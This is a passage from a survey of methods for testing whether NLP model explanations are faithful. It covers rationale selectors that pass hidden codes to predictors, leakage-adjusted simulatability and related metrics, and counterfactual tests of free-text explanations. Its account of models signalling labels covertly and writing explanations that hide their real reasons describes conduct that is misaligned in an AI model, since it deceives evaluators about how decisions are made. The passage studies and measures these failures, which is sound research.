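Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this problem extends beyond the example. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected, then the best solution for joint training selects at most one feature. The position of that feature alone identifies the label. They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits with L2X, an existing joint method. With the selector limited to one pixel per image, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

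A rationale can also look sensible when it hides a decision the selector has already made. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid citing a country as a reason for a bad review. In this model, "Iran" is the stronger clue to a negative label, so the selector uses it to decide but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer, although the predictor never reads either word. The rationale therefore contains everything the predictor used but leaves out the reason for the answer.

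Jethani and colleagues found a similar gap with features that determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level may make a heart scan the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use troponin to choose between the two and then leave it out of the rationale. In artificial datasets where a feature of this kind mattered in every case, three joint methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time.

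### Detecting a code

To see whether selections carry hidden information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from only the pattern of selected positions, without the words. On IMDb film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54% for FRESH. They then used the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, which predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 58% of the time, against 51% for the same counts over the full review.

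They cautioned that this doesn't prove the predictor uses such signals, only that nothing prevents it from doing so. A selector that picks words only for their meaning could also leave a pattern, for instance if reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence.

EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' metric, is a more direct test because its separate predictor is trained on randomly masked inputs rather than the selector's choices. In the toy case, commas appear in both positive and negative reviews, so the predictor stays near 50% when the input is only a comma. On the one-pixel digits, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, about chance for ten digits. ROAR wouldn't catch the code, because it retrains a model on the selections, and that model can learn the code. But Hsia and colleagues showed that EVAL-X can miss other kinds of hidden signal.

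People can play the same role, since nobody has taught them the code. Jain and colleagues showed annotators only the selected passages from 100 film reviews and asked for the label. The annotators were right on 92% with FRESH's passages, 88% with the jointly trained model's and 84% with random passages of the same length, so the film selections contained evidence that people could read. On 100 MultiRC questions, they were right on 57% with the joint model's passages and 65% with random ones. This is weak evidence of a code, because the sample is small and a selector that chose poor passages would produce the same result.

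### Designs that leave less room for a code

Training the extractor and predictor separately removes the reward for passing a code between them. In FRESH, the extractor's scores come from a classifier trained before the predictor. But the predictor still learns from the extractor's selections and will use any pattern it finds in them, which may be why the position test result was slightly above chance. Jethani and colleagues went further with REAL-X, which trains the predictor only on random selections and trains the selector to do well with that predictor. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and 86.7% under EVAL-X.

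*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. It would penalise a selector that chose the comma and left out the praise for the romance. The paper also tried a selector that predicts the label before choosing words. This makes a code easier to form, since an accurate selector only has to encode its prediction in the words it chooses, so the paper treats the complement predictor as critical for that design.

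Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, dropped the separate selector. Their model splits a document into sentences and answers the question from each sentence alone. It outputs the most confident answer, with the sentence that produced it as the rationale. Training weights each sentence's error by the model's confidence in that sentence, so the model learns to be confident where it is right. Glockner et al. wanted to avoid both costly human highlights and REINFORCE. The design also seems to prevent signalling, because no part of the model reads the whole document before choosing.

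Without any human highlights, this model was right on 90.1% of FEVER claims, almost the same as BERT on full texts (90.2%). It also came close on MultiRC (66.8% against 67.7%), although those questions are supposed to need at least two sentences. Its chosen sentences often missed the marked evidence there, so it was probably relying on shortcuts, which the design makes visible. On film reviews it managed only 60.6%, against 90.1%. A review usually contains both praise and complaint, and the sentence that gives the most confident prediction may not match the overall verdict. The rationale is also faithful only at the sentence level, because it doesn't show which words mattered.

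Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. In their predict-select-verify scheme, the predictor answers from the full text, the selector then looks for a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone. Because the selection comes after the answer, it cannot change the answer or reduce accuracy. By comparison, the jointly trained model above dropped from an F1 of 0.95 to 0.87 on film reviews, which means 160% more error. However, predict-select-verify supports a weaker claim. The highlight supports the answer, but the predictor may have used anything else in the text, so the evaluator still has to explain a classifier that read everything.

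### Why the idea fitted free text badly

All of these designs assume that a good rationale is enough to answer from. That is reasonable for film reviews, where people can usually tell the verdict from a highlighted passage. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the assumption for free-text rationales. They trained one T5 model to answer from human-written rationales alone (plus the answer options, for CoS-E) and another to answer from both the rationale and the original input. They scored both models on human-written rationales from the test data.

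| What the model reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Rationale and input | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Gain from the input, in points | 1.05 | 5.58 | 12.21 |

The gap on CoS-E exists because people wrote the explanations for a reader who could also see the question, not because the explanations are bad. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense alongside a question about what people are trying to do, but a model that sees only this sentence and three options is solving a different problem. The gain on e-SNLI is small probably because its annotators were asked to write self-contained explanations. Even the high scores need careful interpretation, since an explanation can simply give away the label.

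Generated rationales did much worse. When a separately trained T5 wrote the rationales, the rationale-only model got 53.47% on CoS-E v1.0. Other figures from Wiegreffe and colleagues imply that T5 gets about 69% from the question alone, so answering through a written rationale lowered accuracy by roughly 16 points. With rationales from a self-rationalizing model, which also produces an answer, the rationale-only model got 62.00%. A model that wasn't trained to answer the questions has to guess which answer its rationale should support, and its mistakes carry over to the second model.

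Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that sufficiency is not universally valid and that pipelines are a poor fit for reasoning tasks. I think the evidence supports this more for CoS-E than for e-SNLI, where the gap is about one point. They turned instead to self-rationalizing models, which don't guarantee a connection between the answer and the explanation, so they had to look for other evidence of one.

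### Answering only from written reasoning

A system that hides the question and answers from a chain of thought would have both problems. For the 90-kilometre drive, the step "90 divided by 60 is 1.5" doesn't show whether the answer should be in hours, in minutes or as an arrival time. The reasoning model can fix this by restating the question, but then the answering model can solve the problem itself and ignore the steps. Signalling is also easier than with highlights, because free text can encode the answer in its wording or state it outright.

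*PINTO* (2022), a later pipeline, gets its rationales by prompting a language model and trains its answering model with an extra counterfactual objective meant to make it follow the rationale more closely. It beat the baselines on both accuracy and measured faithfulness. In ordinary chain of thought, the model still sees the question when it answers, so its reasoning is not faithful by construction and evaluators have to test it.

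## Testing free-text explanations by asking an observer to predict the model

Evaluators can test a written explanation by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, as it should if it shows how the model reached that answer. They can't score the explanation by erasing it, because its words are not part of the input. If a model picks "have fun" and then writes "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", deleting that sentence can't change an answer the model has already given.

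### Predicting the model's answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this test, which they called forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model mislabels a favourable review, for example, the observer has to predict the wrong label. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can make these predictions. The test therefore differs from asking whether explanations help people make better decisions, a criterion that Jacovi and Goldberg reject as evidence of faithfulness.

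An observer can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, since a good model mostly gives the correct one. Doshi-Velez and Kim's description doesn't allow for this, but later evaluators subtract a baseline:

simulatability = accuracy given the input and the explanation − accuracy given the input alone

If an observer correctly predicts 73 of a model's 100 answers from the questions alone and 87 when also given the explanations, the explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 14 percentage points.

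### How leakage spoils the score

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer just by revealing it. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), this makes forward simulation trivial for many explanation methods. LIME, for example, comes with a predicted probability. Free text can reveal the answer even more easily. An observer who reads "The answer is exhaustion" can name the model's answer without learning why the model chose it. This is label leakage, and subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation doesn't remove it, because the observer couldn't read the answer off the question alone.

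Leakage can also be less blatant. One e-SNLI premise describes a man of the cloth putting a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is "The men are at church." The human explanation for the label "neutral" was "You can not infer they are at church." Its phrasing reveals the label without giving a reason for it.

Evaluators can't discard every explanation that leaks the label, because good explanations usually do. The explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" points to contradiction and is also the right reason for that label. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label.

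### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed to keep the leaking explanations but average them separately. Their metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), replaces the human observer with a model, called the simulator:

1. Train a T5 model to predict the answers of the model under test from its inputs and explanations. In randomly chosen training examples, drop either the whole input or the whole explanation.
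2. For each test example, ask the simulator for the answer three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.
3. If the simulator gets the answer from the explanation alone, count the explanation as leaking.
4. Score each example 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
5. Average these scores within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, then average the two results.

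LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking examples + average gain on non-leaking examples)

Random dropping trains one simulator on all three tasks. Simulators trained without it relied too heavily on explanations and, given only the input, did worse than models trained only on inputs. That would have lowered the baseline and inflated every gain measured against it.

A score of −1 usually means the explanation misled the simulator. For example, the answer to the question "When are people buying products more?" was "economic boom", but the human explanation in CoS-E was only "being able to use", which was one of the wrong options.

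In an invented case, a model explains 100 answers, and 80 of the explanations leak.

| | Examples | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 78 | 60 | 18 / 80 = 22.5 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 9 | 13 | −4 / 20 = −20 points |
| All | 100 | 87 | 73 | 14 points |

Explanations that gave the answer away raised the observer's accuracy by 22.5 points and the others lowered it by 20, so LAS is (22.5 − 20) / 2 = 1.25 points, compared with a raw gain of 14.

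### What LAS found

Hase and colleagues scored human explanations and the four T5-based designs. Each table cell gives LAS in points, then the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation. Cells for models also give BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 / 98.36 | 14.73 / 90.11 |
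| MT-Re | −15.83 / 93.72 / 19.54 | −7.07 / 81.05 / 6.33 |
| MT-Ra | 4.34 / 99.97 / 19.41 | −1.31 / 92.31 / 5.43 |
| ST-Re | 0.55 / 93.87 / 19.96 | 3.76 / 82.21 / 7.12 |
| ST-Ra | 6.74 / 99.84 / 20.94 | 10.32 / 88.53 / 7.14 |

The designs that explain a given answer (Ra) beat those that explain before answering (Re). MT-Re did badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. ST-Re's explanations tended to leak on examples whose answers were already easy to guess from the input, so they had little room to improve the simulator's predictions.

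ST-Ra scored close to human explanations on CoS-E and slightly above them on e-SNLI, but the e-SNLI lead is smaller than the margin of error on ST-Ra's score (±4.53 points at 95% confidence). Retraining with other random seeds changed MT-Re's e-SNLI score from −15.83 to −5.55 and −4.66, though the ranking of the designs stayed mostly the same.

Hase and colleagues report that BLEU doesn't correlate with LAS. On e-SNLI, MT-Re and MT-Ra differ by 0.13 in BLEU but by 20 points in LAS, so an evaluator shouldn't substitute one metric for the other. But on CoS-E, the two designs with the highest BLEU also had the highest LAS, and a handful of systems is too few to rule out a relation. A stronger objection to BLEU applies even if the two metrics correlate. If the correct label is A and the model answers B, BLEU rewards an explanation that argues for A, which can't be why the model answered B.

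Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that raised the simulator's confidence in the answer when it saw both input and explanation, with a penalty for raising it from the explanation alone. For MT-Ra on CoS-E, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, so LAS was harder to raise than the erasure scores that Hsia and colleagues inflated.

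### Comparing the simulator with people

Three of the LAS researchers acted as the simulator on 600 examples, and none saw the same example in two roles. Their leakage judgements had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.53 with the model's, and their example-level LAS scores had a correlation of 0.29.

The disagreements matter more than the coefficients indicate. The simulator classed 214 of the 600 explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could name the answer from 87 (41%) of those, so many did leak, at least to human readers. The simulator and the researchers also disagreed about which explanations help. The simulator scored 159 examples 1, and the researchers agreed on 50 of them. They scored most of the rest 0, often because they could already predict the answer from the input.

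Hase and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 for whether they showed why someone had picked the answer. LAS didn't predict the ratings. The best predictor was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that allowed this were rated 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 higher on e-SNLI. The effect is small, but it means raters, too, may reward an explanation for giving the answer away. An evaluator who validates a leakage-proof metric against crowd ratings could therefore reject it for a worse one.

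### What LAS leaves open

Because LAS weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, a few examples can have great influence. With 97% leakage, the remaining 3% of explanations carry half the score, so each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. The confidence intervals therefore widen when the non-leaking group is small. Hase and colleagues tested the two-group split by sorting examples into as many as 100 levels of leakage, and LAS typically changed by less than one point. This shows that the number of groups matters little, but not that averaging across groups removes the reward for leaking. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether it does, especially for trivial explanations that leak the label, and *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that the adjustment may fail when leakage is heavy.

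In the invented case, the simulator was wrong on 11 of the 20 examples with non-leaking explanations. If the developer adds "so the answer is …" to ten of those 11 explanations, they leak, and the simulator gets all ten examples right. If it had been right on five of the ten without any explanation, the gain becomes 23 / 90 = 25.6 points for the 90 leaking examples and 1 / 10 = 10 points for the ten non-leaking ones. LAS rises from 1.25 to 17.8, although the developer only restated answers, because ten explanations that had lowered the non-leaking group's gain are no longer in that group.

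Whether explanations help also depends on which model is used as the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa on e-SNLI, the LAS of the same human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Across datasets, people and models were each better at simulating their own kind.

Even a perfect simulator could not show whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model calls long reviews favourable and short ones unfavourable, and explains a favourable verdict with "the reviewer praises the acting". A simulator that reads this explanation will correctly predict "favourable" more often. LAS treats an explanation as faithful if it makes the model easier to predict, so this one scores well even though it doesn't mention length. To catch the problem, an evaluator would have to lengthen the review or remove the praise and check whether the prediction still holds. Later researchers did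 test explanations on changed inputs.

### FRAME and the simulator's prior knowledge

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested the metrics by giving them explanations whose score they could predict. Their reference explanation was the model's answer itself, since nothing can be more consistent with an answer than the answer. They set three requirements:

- The reference explanation should get the highest score.
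- The score should stay the same when they reword the reference without changing its meaning, and change when they alter its meaning.
- The score for the reference should not depend on how good the model is at its task.

Simulators pretrained on large amounts of text did poorly on the first and third requirements. On e-SNLI, a T5 simulator trained on the model's answers, much like the one in LAS, gained only 9.1 points from being told the answer. It could presumably predict about nine answers in ten from the input alone, so no explanation could have added much. The reference's score also differed by 33 points between examples the model got right and those it got wrong. A pretrained simulator can usually predict the correct answer from the input alone, so explanations look more useful when the model errs.

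To fix this, Chan and colleagues trained the simulators from scratch. Being told the answer then added 54.8 points on e-SNLI, and the gap between right and wrong predictions shrank to 1.9. On CoS-E, however, a pretrained simulator trained on the correct labels reacted more strongly than the new metric when the researchers changed the meaning of the reference.

Testing the idea on people required annotators without prior knowledge, so every letter of 50 CoS-E questions was shifted one place in the alphabet, turning "hello" into "ifmmp". Five annotators had to learn the model's behaviour from a few encrypted examples. Being told the answer improved their accuracy by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 for annotators working on ordinary text.

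FRAME corrects the baseline but doesn't address leakage. Its first requirement gives the top score to an explanation that states the model's answer, which LAS was designed to discount. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer reveals very little about how the model reached it, and conclude that consistency between explanation and answer can't capture faithfulness by itself. They also identify a dilemma for any simulator. It must differ from the model under test, or it will predict every answer perfectly from the input, but it must reason similarly enough for its reactions to be informative about that model. Training the simulator from scratch makes the second condition harder to meet.

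### REV and new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, asked how much an explanation adds beyond the question and the answer. They first write a vacuous explanation that joins the two into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two T5 models to produce the correct label, one from the vacuous statement b and the other from b together with a human explanation r. The score for an explanation of answer y is:

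REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the model that reads only the vacuous statement gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.45 and the model that also reads the explanation gives it 0.90, REV is log 2, or about 0.69. An explanation that repeats the vacuous statement scores about 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0.

Chen and colleagues compared REV with LAS and with rationale quality (RQ), a simulatability score from Wiegreffe and colleagues that uses correct labels in place of the model's answers. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with fuller human explanations than CoS-E, LAS and RQ gave vacuous explanations high scores, while REV gave them low scores, as it was designed to. People who judged 230 examples ranked a model that answered first above one that explained first. REV ranked the two models the same way, while LAS and RQ reversed the order.

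Human explanations scored 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, where a model's explanations of the correct answers scored 0.41. This fits other evidence that the CoS-E explanations are poor. On e-SNLI, human explanations scored 0.08 and every model's scored below 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". The baseline may also be responsible, because the vacuous statement for an entailment pair already says that the premise implies the hypothesis. This nearly reveals the label, so an explanation can add little.

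Chen and colleagues also used REV in an early test of chains of thought, scoring the reasoning of GPT-3 and LaMDA on commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close (0.92 and 0.99). Each model's reasoning scored about as well when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so the reasoning supported whatever answer followed it. REV can't show that the reasoning produced the answer, because its evaluating models are trained on human explanations of correct labels, not on the behavior of the model under test.

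### RORA and unlearning the leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to make the evaluating model ignore leakage altogether. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a small, simple classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, and use integrated gradients to find the words it relies on. A small model is unlikely to learn reasoning, so these words are probably the leaks.
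2. For every possible label, make a copy of the data in which a T5 model rewrites only those words to suit that label. The correct label stays attached to every copy.
3. Train the evaluating model on all the copies, with a penalty if the best predictor for one copy differs from the best predictor for another.

One question in StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps, comes with the facts "Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." If an explanation ends with "The answer is True", one copy will say "True" and another "False" while the label remains "True". The evaluating model can't be right on both copies by reading that sentence, so it has to use the facts. The final score compares it with a model that sees only the question:

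RORA = average of [log p(answer | question, explanation) − log p(answer | question)]

Blanking out the leaking words wouldn't work, because the gaps can also reveal the answer. In English, a gap before a verb in an unexpected form probably replaces a negation.

On StrategyQA, Jiang and colleagues compared the metrics on human-collected facts and on explanations that they had constructed to leak.

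| Explanation | LAS | RQ | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.024 | 0.138 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.406 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | 0.131 | 0.376 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | undefined | 0.406 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gave the facts about the same score with and without the answer, and scored them well above the two empty explanations. LAS was undefined in two rows because the simulator classed every explanation as leaking, which left no non-leaking explanations to average. REV gave its best score to the bare answer. With only two labels, the vacuous statement largely determines the label, so REV's baseline fails. REV ranked the four kinds of explanation sensibly on ECQA, where the options change from question to question, but Jiang and colleagues found that an explanation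 that merely restated the question scored 0.436.

The RORA paper also compared its scores with human ratings of explanations written by four language models. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did. For individual explanations, its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. The method has settings to tune, and if the penalty in the third stage is too strong, the evaluating model also unlearns the useful content and scores fall towards zero.

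RORA addresses the leakage objection better than earlier metrics, but it is further from a test of faithfulness than LAS was. The language models received each question with its correct answer and wrote an explanation of that answer, so the explanations weren't accounts of the models' own decisions. RORA measures how much an explanation supports an answer, and the human ratings measured much the same thing. Jiang and colleagues note that RORA also doesn't check whether the explanation is true or consistent.

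### Keeping the explanation out of the test

Another way to stop leakage is to withhold the explanation when the observer makes its prediction. In *Evaluating Explanations*, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers and explanations, then predicts the teacher's answers to new inputs without any explanations. The explanations it learned from can't reveal the answers to these new inputs, so they can improve its predictions only if it learned something general about the teacher from them.

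This tests something different from LAS, and the two approaches can disagree. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares students of this kind with judges, which are models that read the explanation when they make a prediction. For explanations that put feature scores into a sentence template, student and judge results correlated weakly or negatively. An explanation may therefore help a reader with the case it explains but be a poor example to learn from.

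Large language models have made it easier to run such tests without training a student. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a classifier's past answers with explanations and asked it to predict the classifier's answers to new texts. They chose the new texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, and a simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names, and none of the classifier's answers, scored above 0.7. To do so, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

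Explanations in the form of highlighted words, written rationales or lists of concepts gave at most small gains with three of the four simulators, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, though they can't exclude that the explanations held little useful information. The largest gains came on emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own knowledge helps less.

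An earlier protocol had tried to prevent this by renaming the classes Class_0, Class_1, etc., which forces the simulator to work out from the examples what each one means. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation that named the predicted class, pairing Class_0 with the word "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based method they tried. The explanation did not accompany the test texts, but it revealed what the labels meant. They recommend including such a baseline in any comparison, using several simulators, and choosing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, since in those cases its prediction differs from the correct answer.

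## Testing free-text explanations by changing the input

To find out whether an explanation gives a model's real reason, an evaluator can change the input and see how the answer and explanation change. The weakest test checks only that the answer and explanation depend on the same input. A stronger one checks whether the explanation mentions a word that changed the answer, and the most demanding checks whether the stated reasons alone lead to the answer.

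### Breaking the answer and the explanation together

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs that a self-rationalizing T5 model's answers and explanations are linked. One sign is robustness equivalence, meaning that noise in the input should damage both outputs at about the same noise level. They added zero-mean random noise to the word embeddings and raised its variance in steps. At each step they counted how many labels had changed and scored the explanations by rationale quality (RQ), their version of simulatability, in which a second model has to choose the correct label. If the labels changed while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly linked.

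On CoS-E version 1.0, label accuracy and explanation quality deteriorated at about the same noise level. Accuracy fell most between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Asked about the hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" with a usable explanation up to a variance of 15. At 20 it gave no answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 30 it repeated "a indigestion". Above 20, the quality score rises again although the explanations are gibberish, probably because the second model ignores them and answers from the question. An evaluator who looked only at the score could mistake this for a recovery.

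The other sign is feature importance agreement, in which the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues computed gradient scores separately for the two outputs. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words for one output, retrained the model as in ROAR, and measured how much the other output got worse. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than masking random words did, but less than masking the words that mattered for the label. Masking the words that mattered for the label also made the explanations worse than random masking did. Both results held on e-SNLI and on the two versions of CoS-E.

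Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Two separate networks, one that only answers and one that only explains, could both fail at a similar noise level because the text has become unreadable. They might also rely on the same words, since "hamburger with friends" matters both for answering the question and for writing a sensible justification. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) adds that the thresholds for calling two responses similar were loose, so the models may have passed too easily. Neither test checks whether the model used the reason given in its explanation.

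### Inserting a word that flips the answer

Atanasova and colleagues check the content of the explanation by inserting words into the input until the model's answer changes. Because the insertion is the only difference between the two inputs, the new answer depends on it, and they expect the new explanation to mention it.

To find such words, they trained another T5 model as an editor. In training, it received inputs with one to three consecutive tokens masked, along with the label that the model under test had predicted, and learned to restore the missing text. This taught it which words tend to go with which label. For the test, they gave it a different label and had it propose four insertions at each of four random positions. As a baseline, they inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, drawn from the dictionary database WordNet, with the same number of positions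 and candidates.

In one example from e-SNLI, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. After the editor changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the answer, but the word did not appear in the explanation, so the explanation counts as unfaithful.

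Each cell below combines the results for the editor's insertions and the random ones. It gives the share of inputs for which some insertion changed the answer, the share of those inputs whose explanation left out the insertion, and the share of all inputs for which both happened.

| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Re | 64.98% / 53.29% / 34.63% | 59.89% / 85.26% / 51.06% | 61.10% / 78.89% / 48.20% |
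| MT-Ra | 63.84% / 48.63% / 31.05% | 56.81% / 85.58% / 48.62% | 58.10% / 73.84% / 42.90% |
| ST-Re | 61.15% / 58.27% / 35.63% | 67.45% / 87.54% / 59.04% | 62.90% / 77.42% / 48.70% |
| ST-Ra | 67.31% / 55.03% / 37.04% | 63.62% / 81.77% / 52.02% | 61.80% / 83.98% / 51.90% |

The test found unfaithful explanations for up to 37.04% of inputs on e-SNLI and up to 59.04% on CoS-E. The highest figure was for ST-Re, the design in which the answering model receives the explanation first. Camburu and colleagues had suggested that ST-Re might be more faithful than MT-Re, but on all three datasets the test found unfaithful explanations slightly or considerably more often with ST-Re.

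The editor changed the answer on 50% to 60% of e-SNLI inputs, while random words changed it on 35% to 39%. But when an inserted word did change the answer, the explanations left out random words more often than the editor's words. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because random words are rarer in the dataset than the words the editor learned to insert.

### What a missing word proves

These percentages depend on how many insertions were tried, so they do not estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses the test, counts an input as unfaithful if the explanation leaves out the inserted word for at least one altered version. Suppose each insertion had a 3% chance of changing the answer without appearing in the explanation. If the attempts were independent, 16 insertions would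 lead the test to count 39% of inputs as unfaithful, and 32 would raise that to 62% for the same model. Results from two studies are comparable only if both searched equally hard.

An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other parts of the text. In another e-SNLI example, the premise has two women at a bar and the hypothesis has three, and the model correctly answered "contradiction". When the editor changed the hypothesis to "Three women are together at a bar", the model switched to "entailment" and explained that "Two women are three women." The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "together". But if the extra word made the model lose track of the numbers, the explanation, though absurd, describes the mistake fairly accurately.

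Atanasova and colleagues recognize this possibility but think it is rare, especially for insertions. They also argue that an explanation should mention the edit anyway, because the model changed its answer after the edit. This is reasonable if an explanation must include whatever changed the answer, but less convincing if it only has to give some of the reasons. They accept that an explanation can omit the inserted word and still report other factors correctly.

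Matching words to check for a mention causes errors in both directions. An explanation that paraphrases the inserted word fails the test, while one that calls it irrelevant passes. Atanasova and colleagues read 100 explanations per model and found no paraphrases, so missed paraphrases hardly affected their results. Today's models vary their wording much more than a T5 model trained on short human explanations, but a language model could judge mentions instead. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) took this approach with images from which an editing system had removed an object. In a manual audit of 141 examples, the judge was right 92.2% of the time about whether the explanation mentioned the change.

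### Building a new input from the stated reasons

Atanasova and colleagues' counterfactual test examines the model's explanation for an altered input. Their other test takes the explanation of the original answer and checks whether the reasons in it would lead the model to that answer again. This is the sufficiency idea from extractive rationales, except that a free-text explanation must first be turned into a new input, whereas highlighted words can be used as one directly.

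Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y" (for entailment) or "Just because X does not mean Y" (for neutral). An earlier study listed templates that cover 97.4% of the explanations in the training data. The test makes X the new premise and Y the new hypothesis, and keeps the pair only if both contain a subject and a verb.

One hypothesis described people "having a chat before going into the work building", and the premise showed people talking outside a building with a sign. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." This explanation yields a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment" for the new pair, so its stated reason didn't support its original answer. The real reason may have been the work building, since nothing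 in the premise shows that anyone is about to go inside.

ComVE needs no templates, because the test keeps the sentence that the model picked as nonsensical and replaces the other with the model's explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model picked the second as nonsensical because "Monkeys have short necks." When it had to choose between this explanation and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked its own explanation as the nonsensical one.

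Atanasova and colleagues couldn't write such rules for CoS-E because of the nature of its explanations. They suggest training a model to do the conversion instead. For a question about why nobody understood a drunk person, the explanation "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking" could become the question "What do drunk people have difficulty with?", with "speaking" among the choices.

| Design | e-SNLI: inputs rebuilt | e-SNLI: unfaithful, all inputs | e-SNLI: unfaithful, rebuilt inputs | ComVE: unfaithful, all inputs |
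|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Re | 39.49% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 36.9% |
| MT-Ra | 44.87% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 40.3% |
| ST-Re | 39.99% | 9.7% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| ST-Ra | 43.32% | 9.3% | 21.5% | 28.5% |

The paper's text gives a maximum of 14% for e-SNLI, but the highest figure in its results table is 9.7%. Both are shares of all test inputs, although the test could examine fewer than half of them. Dividing by the number of rebuilt inputs gives 17.4% to 24.3%, which is a fairer comparison with ComVE. ComVE still looks worse on average, but a model choosing between the two new sentences at random would fail half the time, so the 40.3% for MT-Ra is not far from chance.

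A failure here can mean that the explanation left out the real reason, or that it was incomplete by design, like the one about hamburgers with friends. On ComVE, it may just mean that the model wrote a false or clumsy sentence and then judged it to be nonsense. That is a defect, but it doesn't show that the model had another reason for its original answer.

### Comparing mentions with influence

An explanation that repeated the entire input would always pass the counterfactual test, because it would contain the inserted word, without showing which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore argue that an explanation should mention influential words more often than words with little influence. They also object to treating an insertion as influential only when it changes the answer, because a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to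 51% can then count while a shift from 1% to 49% does not.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures influence by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's probabilities before and after the insertion:

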